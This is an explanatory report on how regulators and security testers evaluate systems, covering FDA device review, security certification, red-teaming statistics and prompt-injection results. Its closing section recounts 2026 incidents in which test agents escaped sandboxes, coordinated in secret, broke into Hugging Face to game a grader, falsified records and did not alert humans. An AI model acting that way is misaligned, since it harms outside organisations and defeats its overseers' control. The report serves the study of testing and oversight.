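Most of the rest use a route called 510(k), named after a section of the law. The maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device that is already legally on the market. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that the agency compares the two devices' intended use and technology. A device with different technology can pass unless it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.

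A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can use the De Novo route. The FDA reviews the evidence and, if it grants the request, creates a new category of device. It can attach special controls, such as required clinical data or warnings on the label. LumineticsCore used this route in 2018. Two years later a competitor, EyeArt, reached the market through 510(k) with LumineticsCore as its predicate.

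US law therefore treats a lack of precedent as routine, which weakens the claim that established testing cannot handle new things. But De Novo only makes up for a missing predicate. The maker still has to state what the device is for, and the FDA has to be able to judge that the risk is at most moderate.

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive, because it finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. In an earlier version with 1,247 entries, FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 devices (96%) cleared through 510(k). The FDA had authorised ten AI-enabled devices in the first ten years and 253 in 2024.

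Critics object that a comparison can take the place of new evidence. The US Institute of Medicine concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that 510(k) clearance does not establish that a device is safe or effective, and recommended a new system. For example, DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip joint, reached the US market through 510(k) without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after records from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

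Small losses can also add up. Suppose the FDA accepted each new test if its sensitivity was no more than two percentage points below that of its predicate. After five generations, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80%, even though every comparison was acceptable.

The FDA replies that safety and effectiveness underlie all three routes. Under 510(k), the maker must show that the device is as safe and effective as its predicate, and the agency can demand performance tests. The Institute of Medicine itself saw no public health crisis from unsafe devices. The reply is fair for a small change to a well-understood product, where repeating a large trial would be expensive and reveal little. It is weaker when the predicate was poorly tested, because even an accurate comparison with it then proves little. A developer who argues that a new AI model is no riskier than one already on sale has the same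 problem.

### Changes and harm after sale

If the FDA had to review every software update, makers would put off useful improvements. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve specified changes in advance, so the maker can introduce them without another submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of the changes' effects.

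Suppose the maker of an eye-screening program wants to support a second camera. Its plan would name the camera, describe a new set of test photographs and set a minimum sensitivity and specificity. It would also cover possible problems, such as darker pictures. If the new version passes, the maker can release it. If the maker also wants the program to detect glaucoma, it needs a new submission, because the plan covers only the change of camera.

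A developer of general models can copy part of this by fixing a set of tests that every new version must pass. Specifying the changes is harder. The maker of the eye-screening program knows what it will alter and roughly what the change could affect, but a developer training a larger language model wants it to improve at almost everything and finds out afterwards which abilities have changed most. For example, new tests were needed to establish whether GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks.

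A company that builds a medical product on someone else's model has even less control, because the supplier may change the model without notice. The company could negotiate a fixed version or rerun its tests every night. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one that keeps learning during use.

Once a device is on sale, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals have to report certain injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. The agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Such reports can give early warning of an unexpected problem, as they did with heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. They cannot show how common a problem is, because many incidents go unreported and the database does not record how many people used the device without trouble. A register of every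 operation, such as the one in England and Wales, counts both the failures and the total number of operations, so it could show how often the ASR XL failed.

Diagnostic software is especially difficult to monitor through reports. A broken artificial hip causes pain, but a patient whose tumour the software missed goes home reassured. Whoever finds the tumour a year later may not connect the missed diagnosis with the software. Developers of language models have an advantage because they can record and search whole conversations, if their privacy rules allow it. But a conversation doesn't show whether the user took the advice or what happened next.

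### What the FDA has said about generative AI

The FDA told its advisers in 2024 that generative AI can blur a device's intended use. In one of its examples, an app that looks up known interactions between herbs and drugs might start to recommend a different combination, which is a treatment decision, if it uses a generative model with too few restrictions. A program that summarises a doctor's conversation with a patient might insert a diagnosis nobody mentioned. The agency also thought a generative device would often fail the 510(k) comparison with a conventional one, even if both had the same intended use, because the technology raises different questions.

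In November 2025 the advisers discussed an imaginary product, a language model that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression for use at home. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none for mental health. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers wanted trials with participants who resemble real patients, and analyses that consider missed cases and harm. They doubted that people on a waiting list would be a suitable comparison group. Many patients in such studies improve simply because they expect to, so trials normally give the comparison group a convincing imitation of the treatment.

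The FDA then asked the advisers to imagine that the maker widened the intended use step by step. The product would go on sale without a prescription, then diagnose depression by itself, and finally treat several conditions related to sadness. The advisers were more comfortable with mild symptoms than with moderate to severe depression. They agreed that the product would need high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period, and suggested comparing the autonomous version with one that involves a human. They thus asked for more evidence as the product came closer to a general chatbot. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that the committee's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative tools, such as general chatbots.

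Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device yet depends on the definition. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared an UpDoc product through 510(k), with a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The FDA's 2024 definition covers only devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, so the agency may not count UpDoc's product as a generative AI device.

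On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper's web page says that it is not even draft guidance and that it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, says formal policy could take months or years.

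The paper rates a product on two scales. One runs from giving general information to acting without supervision, and the other measures the harm a wrong output could cause. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both are only text. A maker cannot lower the rating by adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor".

The FDA suggests that review before sale should assess a generative device's competence somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. Examiners cannot test a doctor on every possible patient, and the agency considers it equally unreasonable to test a device on every possible input. The maker would first run benchmarks chosen from ten areas, including clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and staying within the device's purpose when users try to push it further. Excessive caution would also count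 against a device, because sending everyone to the emergency department does harm.

The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists five ways to do this, in order of rigour:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden from staff
- having it deal with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its work on real cases
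- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

Many of these outputs have no single correct answer, so the paper suggests comparing them with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the work of a typical clinician. This is a workable reference standard for ordinary medical advice, but it is less useful where good doctors disagree, and a device could be marked wrong for finding something the panel missed.

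As with the bar exam, a model may pass without the wider knowledge that a pass implies in a person. The FDA's list partly addresses this problem because it includes direct tests for some failings that medical examiners can assume a person doesn't have, such as giving a different answer when someone rewords the question. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a more basic gap. Makers are supposed to derive their pass marks from design requirements, but the paper does not explain how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

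The most contested idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers with an interest in cheaper approval, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before sale tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice. The trade makes sense for mistakes that a clinician would notice at once, such as a garbled summary, but it is a poor one for missed diagnoses, because monitoring detects them late or never and the first patients bear the risk.

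The agency is already trying something similar. MedTech Dive describes a pilot programme, TEMPO, that lets companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) says that organisations representing doctors and hospitals want device makers to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best able to evaluate their products.

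### A trial with members of the public

A randomised trial from Oxford shows why benchmark results need to be confirmed with real users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short, doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. The participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

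When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure. Many participants left out important symptoms, and even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, they often didn't include it in their answer. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

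The participants were imagining an illness, and people who really have chest pain may describe it more carefully. The models are also several generations old, and a newer one may ask better follow-up questions that bring out missing symptoms. But a higher exam score would not show that it does, because even the old models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the full description. A maker who stopped testing at the benchmark stage would have reported that figure for a product that may have helped its users no more than a search engine.

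### Approving applications instead of models

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so nobody can say which patients belong in the trial, how common the disease will be among the model's users, or who should supply the correct answers. Without this information, an evaluator cannot calculate the chance that a positive result is correct. The FDA avoids the problem by reviewing finished products rather than the general-purpose foundation models companies build them on. Its discussion paper applies the same rule to generative AI.

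Other regulators could likewise test applications instead of models. A bank that uses a language model to assess loans would state the purpose, the customers and the acceptable error rate, and would test the system on loan applications like those it receives. If ten companies built products on the same model, each would need its own evidence. That is expensive, but evidence from one setting cannot simply replace evidence from another, because prevalence affects how often a positive result is correct and can differ between settings.

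Approval for an intended use leaves a gap when people use a general product for a purpose its maker never declared. At the advisers' meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health. The FDA does not currently review commercial chatbots. Makers also benefit from claiming less, because this can keep their products outside regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools in medicine are "dancing around" the regulated area, for instance by sticking to administrative work. The FDA can look beyond a maker's claims to a product's design and marketing, but these give little evidence of any particular purpose when the product is a general-purpose chatbot.

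Testing applications also fails for abilities that are dangerous in any setting. Suppose a company builds an appointment-booking assistant on a model that can break into well-protected computers. A review of the assistant would check whether it books the right appointments and perhaps, as the FDA's benchmarks would, whether users can get it off topic. This would test the restrictions around the model, but not the harm it could do if someone got past them or stole the model. The restrictions would also make the ability harder to find, because evaluators would be testing a limited version of the model. To learn what the model can do, evaluators need to test it directly, using the best elicitation they can, before anyone builds products on it.

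US law regulates some drugs both by intended use and by potential for misuse. The FDA approves morphine for treating pain, based on evidence from patients in pain. Separate rules restrict who may make, prescribe and possess it, because people can misuse it whatever the label says. An AI regulator could require evidence for each application and also test the model separately for dangerous abilities. The test for dangerous abilities would need no equivalent of a patient population or disease prevalence, since one working attack is enough to show that the ability exists.

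Only the model's developer can easily run that second test, because the companies that build on the model often know little about how it works or what it learned from. The discussion paper describes a voluntary "master file" in which developers could give the FDA this information in confidence, and which device makers could refer to in their own submissions. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to provide one.

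## Security audits and testing against an adversary

Security testers assume that somebody is deliberately looking for the one input that breaks the system. Patients do not pose this threat to a diagnostic device, nor does weather pose it to an aircraft. Testers have worked on that assumption since the 1960s, mostly by setting standards and testing products against them. Baker (2025), in *Cybersecurity Standards and Testing*, calls this approach "at best a partial success".

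### The Orange Book

Early computers stood in locked rooms that only a few trusted people could enter. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once, and customers with secrets had to keep those users apart. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the example of the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which mostly moved ordinary cargo but occasionally flew secret missions. The command wanted to plan both on computers that people without security clearance would also use. A government task force concluded that nobody could make such a system secure with the technology of the time.

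In 1972 an Air Force panel proposed a "reference monitor", a part of the computer that must check every request for information against the security policy. It must also resist tampering and be small and simple enough for people to analyse and test completely. Similarly, Christensen and colleagues could guarantee their collision-avoidance network because it was small enough to check on every entry.

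The Defense Department at first paid contractors to build secure systems, then decided to grade commercial products instead. In August 1983 it published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Products that earned no higher grade were in class D. The table gives simplified descriptions of the other grades and the number of evaluations. The numbers come from Lipner's yearly figures, which include repeat evaluations of some products.

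| Grade | Main addition | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can decide who may read their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each user does, and no remains of deleted files in new ones | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Clearer internal structure and a search for hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | A reference monitor small enough to test thoroughly | 5 |
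| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

From B1 upwards, the rules also restricted programs. A program that had read a secret file could not write to a file that people with lower clearance could read, even if its user wanted it to. Evaluators therefore did not need to establish whether the program was malicious. Security engineers had considered software that works against its owner, and they chose to confine it because they did not expect a test to reveal the software's purpose.

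The evaluators and the makers soon disagreed about what the book required. A draft had named IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but RACF earned only C1 in 1984, apparently because new files could contain data from deleted ones. The two sides argued over terms such as "named objects" in an online forum with more than 2,500 entries. Evaluators also demanded design documents at the lower grades, so makers paid people to write documents that their engineers did not use.

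The Orange Book expected makers to start at C2 and work upwards, but few customers wanted the higher grades. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system built on the strict secrecy rules, it found the system almost unusable. In 1990 the computer maker Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product for lack of a market. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure development programme, thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good. He accepts that most large makers added the C2 features, but considers it an open question whether they would have done so anyway.

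### The Common Criteria

*Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (Schneier, 2001) blamed the Orange Book's failure outside government on expensive testing, the small number of laboratories, and grades that did not suit civilian buyers. Other countries had set up their own schemes, so a maker might have to pay for two evaluations of one product. In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The maker, or sometimes a group of buyers, describes what the product should protect and against which threats, and a laboratory checks the product against that description. The US government had carried out the Orange Book evaluations itself, but Anderson points out in *Why Information Security is Hard* that the maker pays the laboratory under the Common Criteria.

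Security certification was too slow from the start. Kash (2007), in *Faulty criteria*, described government buyers who had to choose between a certified product that was practically obsolete and a current one that nobody had tested. A certificate covers only one version of a product, and makers have to change the product whenever someone finds a flaw.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab reported such a flaw in an Infineon chip that protects YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to websites. The time the chip took for one step of its calculations depended on a secret number. Someone who measured the chip's electromagnetic signals for a few minutes could work out the cryptographic key and copy the device. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of the Common Criteria.

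The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and skill, and NinjaLab still considers it safer to log in with an affected key than without one. The 80 evaluations that missed the flaw were clearly not 80 independent chances to find it, since the chips shared the same code and the laboratories probably looked for similar things. When NinjaLab published its work, the faulty version had a certificate, but Infineon's repair had not yet passed an evaluation, as far as NinjaLab knew. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified in Germany later had to be recertified with updated software.

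By the late 1990s, according to Lipner, independent searches for flaws had shown that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the US branch of the Common Criteria announced that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to testing specific features. Certification continues for smaller products. In December 2025, for example, Germany's information security office certified a family of Infineon chips at a high level of assurance (BSI, 2025). A security chip has a fixed purpose and few functions, unlike a general-purpose operating system or a language model.

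### Two kinds of security test

Organisations that run computer systems commission two kinds of test. In a compliance audit, an auditor compares the organisation's practices with a list of requirements. In a penetration test, hired testers try to break into its systems. Suppose a hospital has a website where patients book appointments and read their medical test results. A penetration test of the site might go as follows.

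1. Scope. The hospital and the testers agree in writing that the testers may attack the website and its database for two weeks, but not the heart monitors on the same network. Without this permission, the testers would be committing a crime.
2. Threat model. They decide who the attacker is, what the attacker wants and what the attacker already has. Here it is a patient with an ordinary account who wants to read other people's results.
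3. Attempted attacks. A tester logs in as a patient, changes the record number in the page's address and sees a stranger's blood test.
4. Finding. The tester writes down the steps, so that the hospital's programmers can repeat them.
5. Severity. The tester scores the flaw, often from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The score depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how far it harms the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data.
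6. Repair. A programmer adds a line of code that checks whether the record belongs to the person who asks for it.
7. Retest. The tester repeats the attack and tries the same trick on other pages, because the programmer may have repaired only one.

A compliance auditor would check whether a hospital installs security updates within a month or closes the accounts of staff who leave. The audit can show that these measures were in place at the time, but not that they would stop an attacker, and the hospital could pass with an exploitable flaw in its website. A penetration test that exploits the flaw shows that one attack works, but it provides little evidence about whether the hospital will install next month's updates.

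Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that standards and tests should take an organisation 80 or 90% of the way, and that its managers should then use their judgement. He also finds it very hard to measure how much any security measure reduces harm, so it is hard to say what these percentages refer to.

RAND, a US research organisation, looked at seven compliance regimes, in fields such as nuclear power and health care, for lessons on security at leading AI laboratories. A compliance audit could show how well a laboratory guards its models against theft, but it would not test what the models do.

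### Why finding no flaw proves little

If the testers at the hospital find nothing, the hospital knows that these people could not get in within two weeks, under this scope and threat model. Someone else may have two years and a different idea. Anderson illustrates the attacker's advantage with a large product that contains a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to appear, on average. An attacker with 1,000 hours a year to spare can expect to find one. A defender with ten million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that they include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but for that the defender would need a hundred million hours.)

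Most bugs don't affect security. If only one in a hundred does, the attacker needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, which is still a hundredth of the time the defender spends. Anderson sees two technical ways to reduce the attacker's advantage. One repair may remove a whole family of bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) blocks a common mistake in all the code it compiles. Engineers can also make the critical part of a system small enough to find every bug in it, which was the idea behind the reference monitor.

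No test before sale can find every flaw, so much of the field now relies on finding and repairing flaws afterwards. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, commonly 90 days, and then publishes. A public catalogue gives each flaw a number so that everyone can check whether they have repaired it. Some companies pay outsiders for the flaws they find. Microsoft's overview of its case studies contrasts this approach with aviation and medical devices, where products must pass strict tests before use. In cybersecurity, tests more often inform people about risks than determine whether a product may be sold.

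### Accident and attack

An ordinary user has an accident when an unlucky input makes a system fail. An attacker can go on trying until it does. For N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the formula that Butler and Finelli used for aircraft software gives the chance of at least one success:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 random attempts. Someone who makes 100,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. At one attempt a second, this takes 28 hours. An attacker who finds a style of request that works once in 100 attempts has the same chance in under two minutes.

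| Attempts | Chance of success at 1 in 100,000 | Chance of success at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | more than 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 63% | practically 100% |
| 300,000 | 95% | practically 100% |

The average failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every input fails once in 100,000 tries, or that one input in 100,000 fails every time. Random sampling gives the same average in both cases, and an attacker choosing inputs blindly has the same odds. But in the second case, an attacker who finds the bad input can reuse it and post it online, and anyone who copies it will succeed on the first try.

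Treating repeated attacks as independent is a strong assumption. The red-teaming company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and that the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The model probably resisted some of the attacks almost every time and others much less often. The attacker was still more than ten times as likely to succeed with a hundred attempts as with one, so a developer who publishes only the single-attempt rate leaves out most of the risk. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking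 evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when a US government institute repeated attacks on AI agents.

The setting can make an even larger difference. VentureBeat reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. A penetration test limited to the coding environment would have missed this vulnerability.

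### What a red-team result is worth

AI companies use "red teaming", a term from military and security practice, for tests in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail. Tori Westerhoff, who leads this work at Microsoft, compares her team to an "indicator light". The team warns that something is wrong, and other people carry out the full measurements and repairs. One successful attack is enough for a warning. In a prompt-injection competition that Gray Swan organised, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and Dziemian (2026) reports that at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

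A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result has no clear meaning until we know how often the same testers succeed against safe and unsafe models. For example, two teams might each test 100 unsafe models and 100 acceptable ones. They are equally successful against the unsafe models, finding a harmful output in 90 of them, but the first team also finds one in 10 of the acceptable models and the second in 85. The first team gives a clean result to 10 unsafe and 90 acceptable models, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. The second team gives a clean result to 10 unsafe and 15 acceptable models, so the chance falls only to 40%.

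These success rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure the first, a company has to give its testers a model known to have the flaw, called a positive control, and record how often they find it. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none publish the result. Doctors measure a test's sensitivity in the same way, on patients known to be ill. However, a flaw that a company plants in a model may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. The second rate is even harder to measure, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

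Kaur also warns against counting too many trials. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt at breaking it, not 100. Fixed lists of prompts have a similar problem, because their writers often produce many versions of one idea. The widely used list AdvBench has 520 prompts. If they were all independent, a test with no failures would put an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. If they came in families of 25 and the results within each family had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 150 independent prompts, and the limit would rise to about 2%. Kaur works for a security firm with an interest in better testing, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

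Testers also differ in consistency and coverage. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models acted as penetration testers against a system with known flaws. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely in 85% of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. A company that ran GPT-4o-mini once would have a 44% chance of missing the full attack. Three independent runs would reduce this to about 9%.

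Gemini Flash-Lite, the more consistent tester, concentrated on the website and never tried a password it had found in one place on another service. Many more runs would probably have left that route untested. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs. The study suggests using the consistent model to confirm a known flaw and the varied one to look for new ones. Both models are small and old, and the study used only one target, so the percentages will not hold elsewhere. But a security manager who hires human testers faces the same choice, and a second team with different habits may find more than the first team would on a second visit.

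Companies often summarise red teaming as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons between these rates can mislead. In one study it re-examines, a new attack method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an established method on 31%. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, while the established method was judged on a single answer. A request that works on average once in 100 tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392.

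The judge can also distort the comparison. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and an automatic judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, it recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Some of the requests in these tests are also not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that only one clearly asked for a violation.

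They do not object to red teaming that looks for examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure a rate. Penetration testers mostly work this way too. Their reports list flaws, and few clients would ask what percentage of the attacks succeeded.

### What carries over to AI models

AI evaluators can use threat models from security testing almost unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to compare attack success rates state what kind of requests the attacker makes, under which conditions and with what resources, and exactly what counts as success. If the study of the 392 tries had included such a statement, its readers could have seen that the two methods faced different tests. Evaluators can also retest after each change, as security testers do. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends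 this, especially after a change to an application's structure, but warns that an auditor may be unable to reproduce an attack success rate from an earlier session.

Outside researchers also need legal protection. Penetration testers have a contract, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It is less clear whether that policy covers someone who gets a chatbot to give dangerous answers, since they may not have broken into anything. An AI company can also close the account of a researcher who violates its terms of use, unless it promises not to.

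The analogy is weakest for repair. NinjaLab could name the step in the calculation that leaked the secret, and Infineon could rewrite it. A model's weights usually contain no single line that a programmer could correct. The developer can train the model further, change its instructions or add a filter. Further training may teach the model to refuse the testers' wording but not the same request in another language. It may also make the model refuse harmless requests, a problem that XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, was designed to detect. A retest therefore has to cover more than the original attack, and Kaur recommends including families of attacks that were not used in the repair.

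Disclosure is also harder when a flaw cannot be fully repaired. A publication deadline gives the maker a reason to repair the flaw quickly, but if the maker can only make an attack less likely to succeed, publication also helps attackers. Attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others, so a researcher may have to warn several companies at once. Some conventional products are also hard to repair after sale. Owners of older YubiKeys, for example, cannot install new firmware on them. Developers who let people download a model's weights face a similar problem, because they cannot force anyone to replace an old copy.

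Severity scores depend on the tester knowing what an attacker could damage. For the hospital, this was a database of medical records. A language model that obeys hidden instructions may only give a strange reply if it is a simple chatbot, but it could send money to a thief if it is an agent with access to a company's bank account. The model's developer cannot give the flaw one score that fits both uses. Some harms do not fit the scale, such as when a model explains how to make a poison. The company's data remain secret, accurate and available, and the victim may never have used the model.

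A developer that cannot repair a model can still confine it, which is the approach the Orange Book took to untrusted programs. A small conventional program outside the model can decide which files an agent may open and which payments need a person's approval. Testers can examine that program line by line, and its protection does not depend on the model behaving well. Confinement can make a system less useful, as the Naval Research Laboratory found. An assistant that may not send any message after reading a private one is safe but not much use. Confinement can also fail, and in 2026 AI agents attacked real systems from inside tests that their developers believed were closed.

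## The 2026 tests in which AI agents attacked outside systems

In the summer of 2026, two failures came to light in which AI agents had attacked outside systems during tests. In one, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during exercises that evaluators had described as simulations. Both companies had set out to measure their models' hacking ability, and then had to work out why the models had attacked outsiders.

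### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work and let some agents run for days. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, but many fetched software from the same internal store.

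Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that for 30 to 40% of the programs, an attacker cannot use the specified flaw to break in, and 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and on July 8 some of them discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the software store. According to OpenAI's technical report, the unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in these messages.

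Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

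OpenAI had earlier warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. OpenAI replaced the store and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the new message board appeared. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was going on. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the break-in the next day.

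### What the agents appeared to want

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the target programs. They held off submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automatic grader would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the flags would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to trick the grader they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

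Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The grader was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report says instead that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts differ less than these counts suggest, because the labels overlap and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass their test, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

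Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." But one agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, all in small trials. The agents' stated purpose was nearly always to fool the automatic grader, and rarely to fool people.

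These findings about motive are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The three investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, since many were millions of words or word fragments long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

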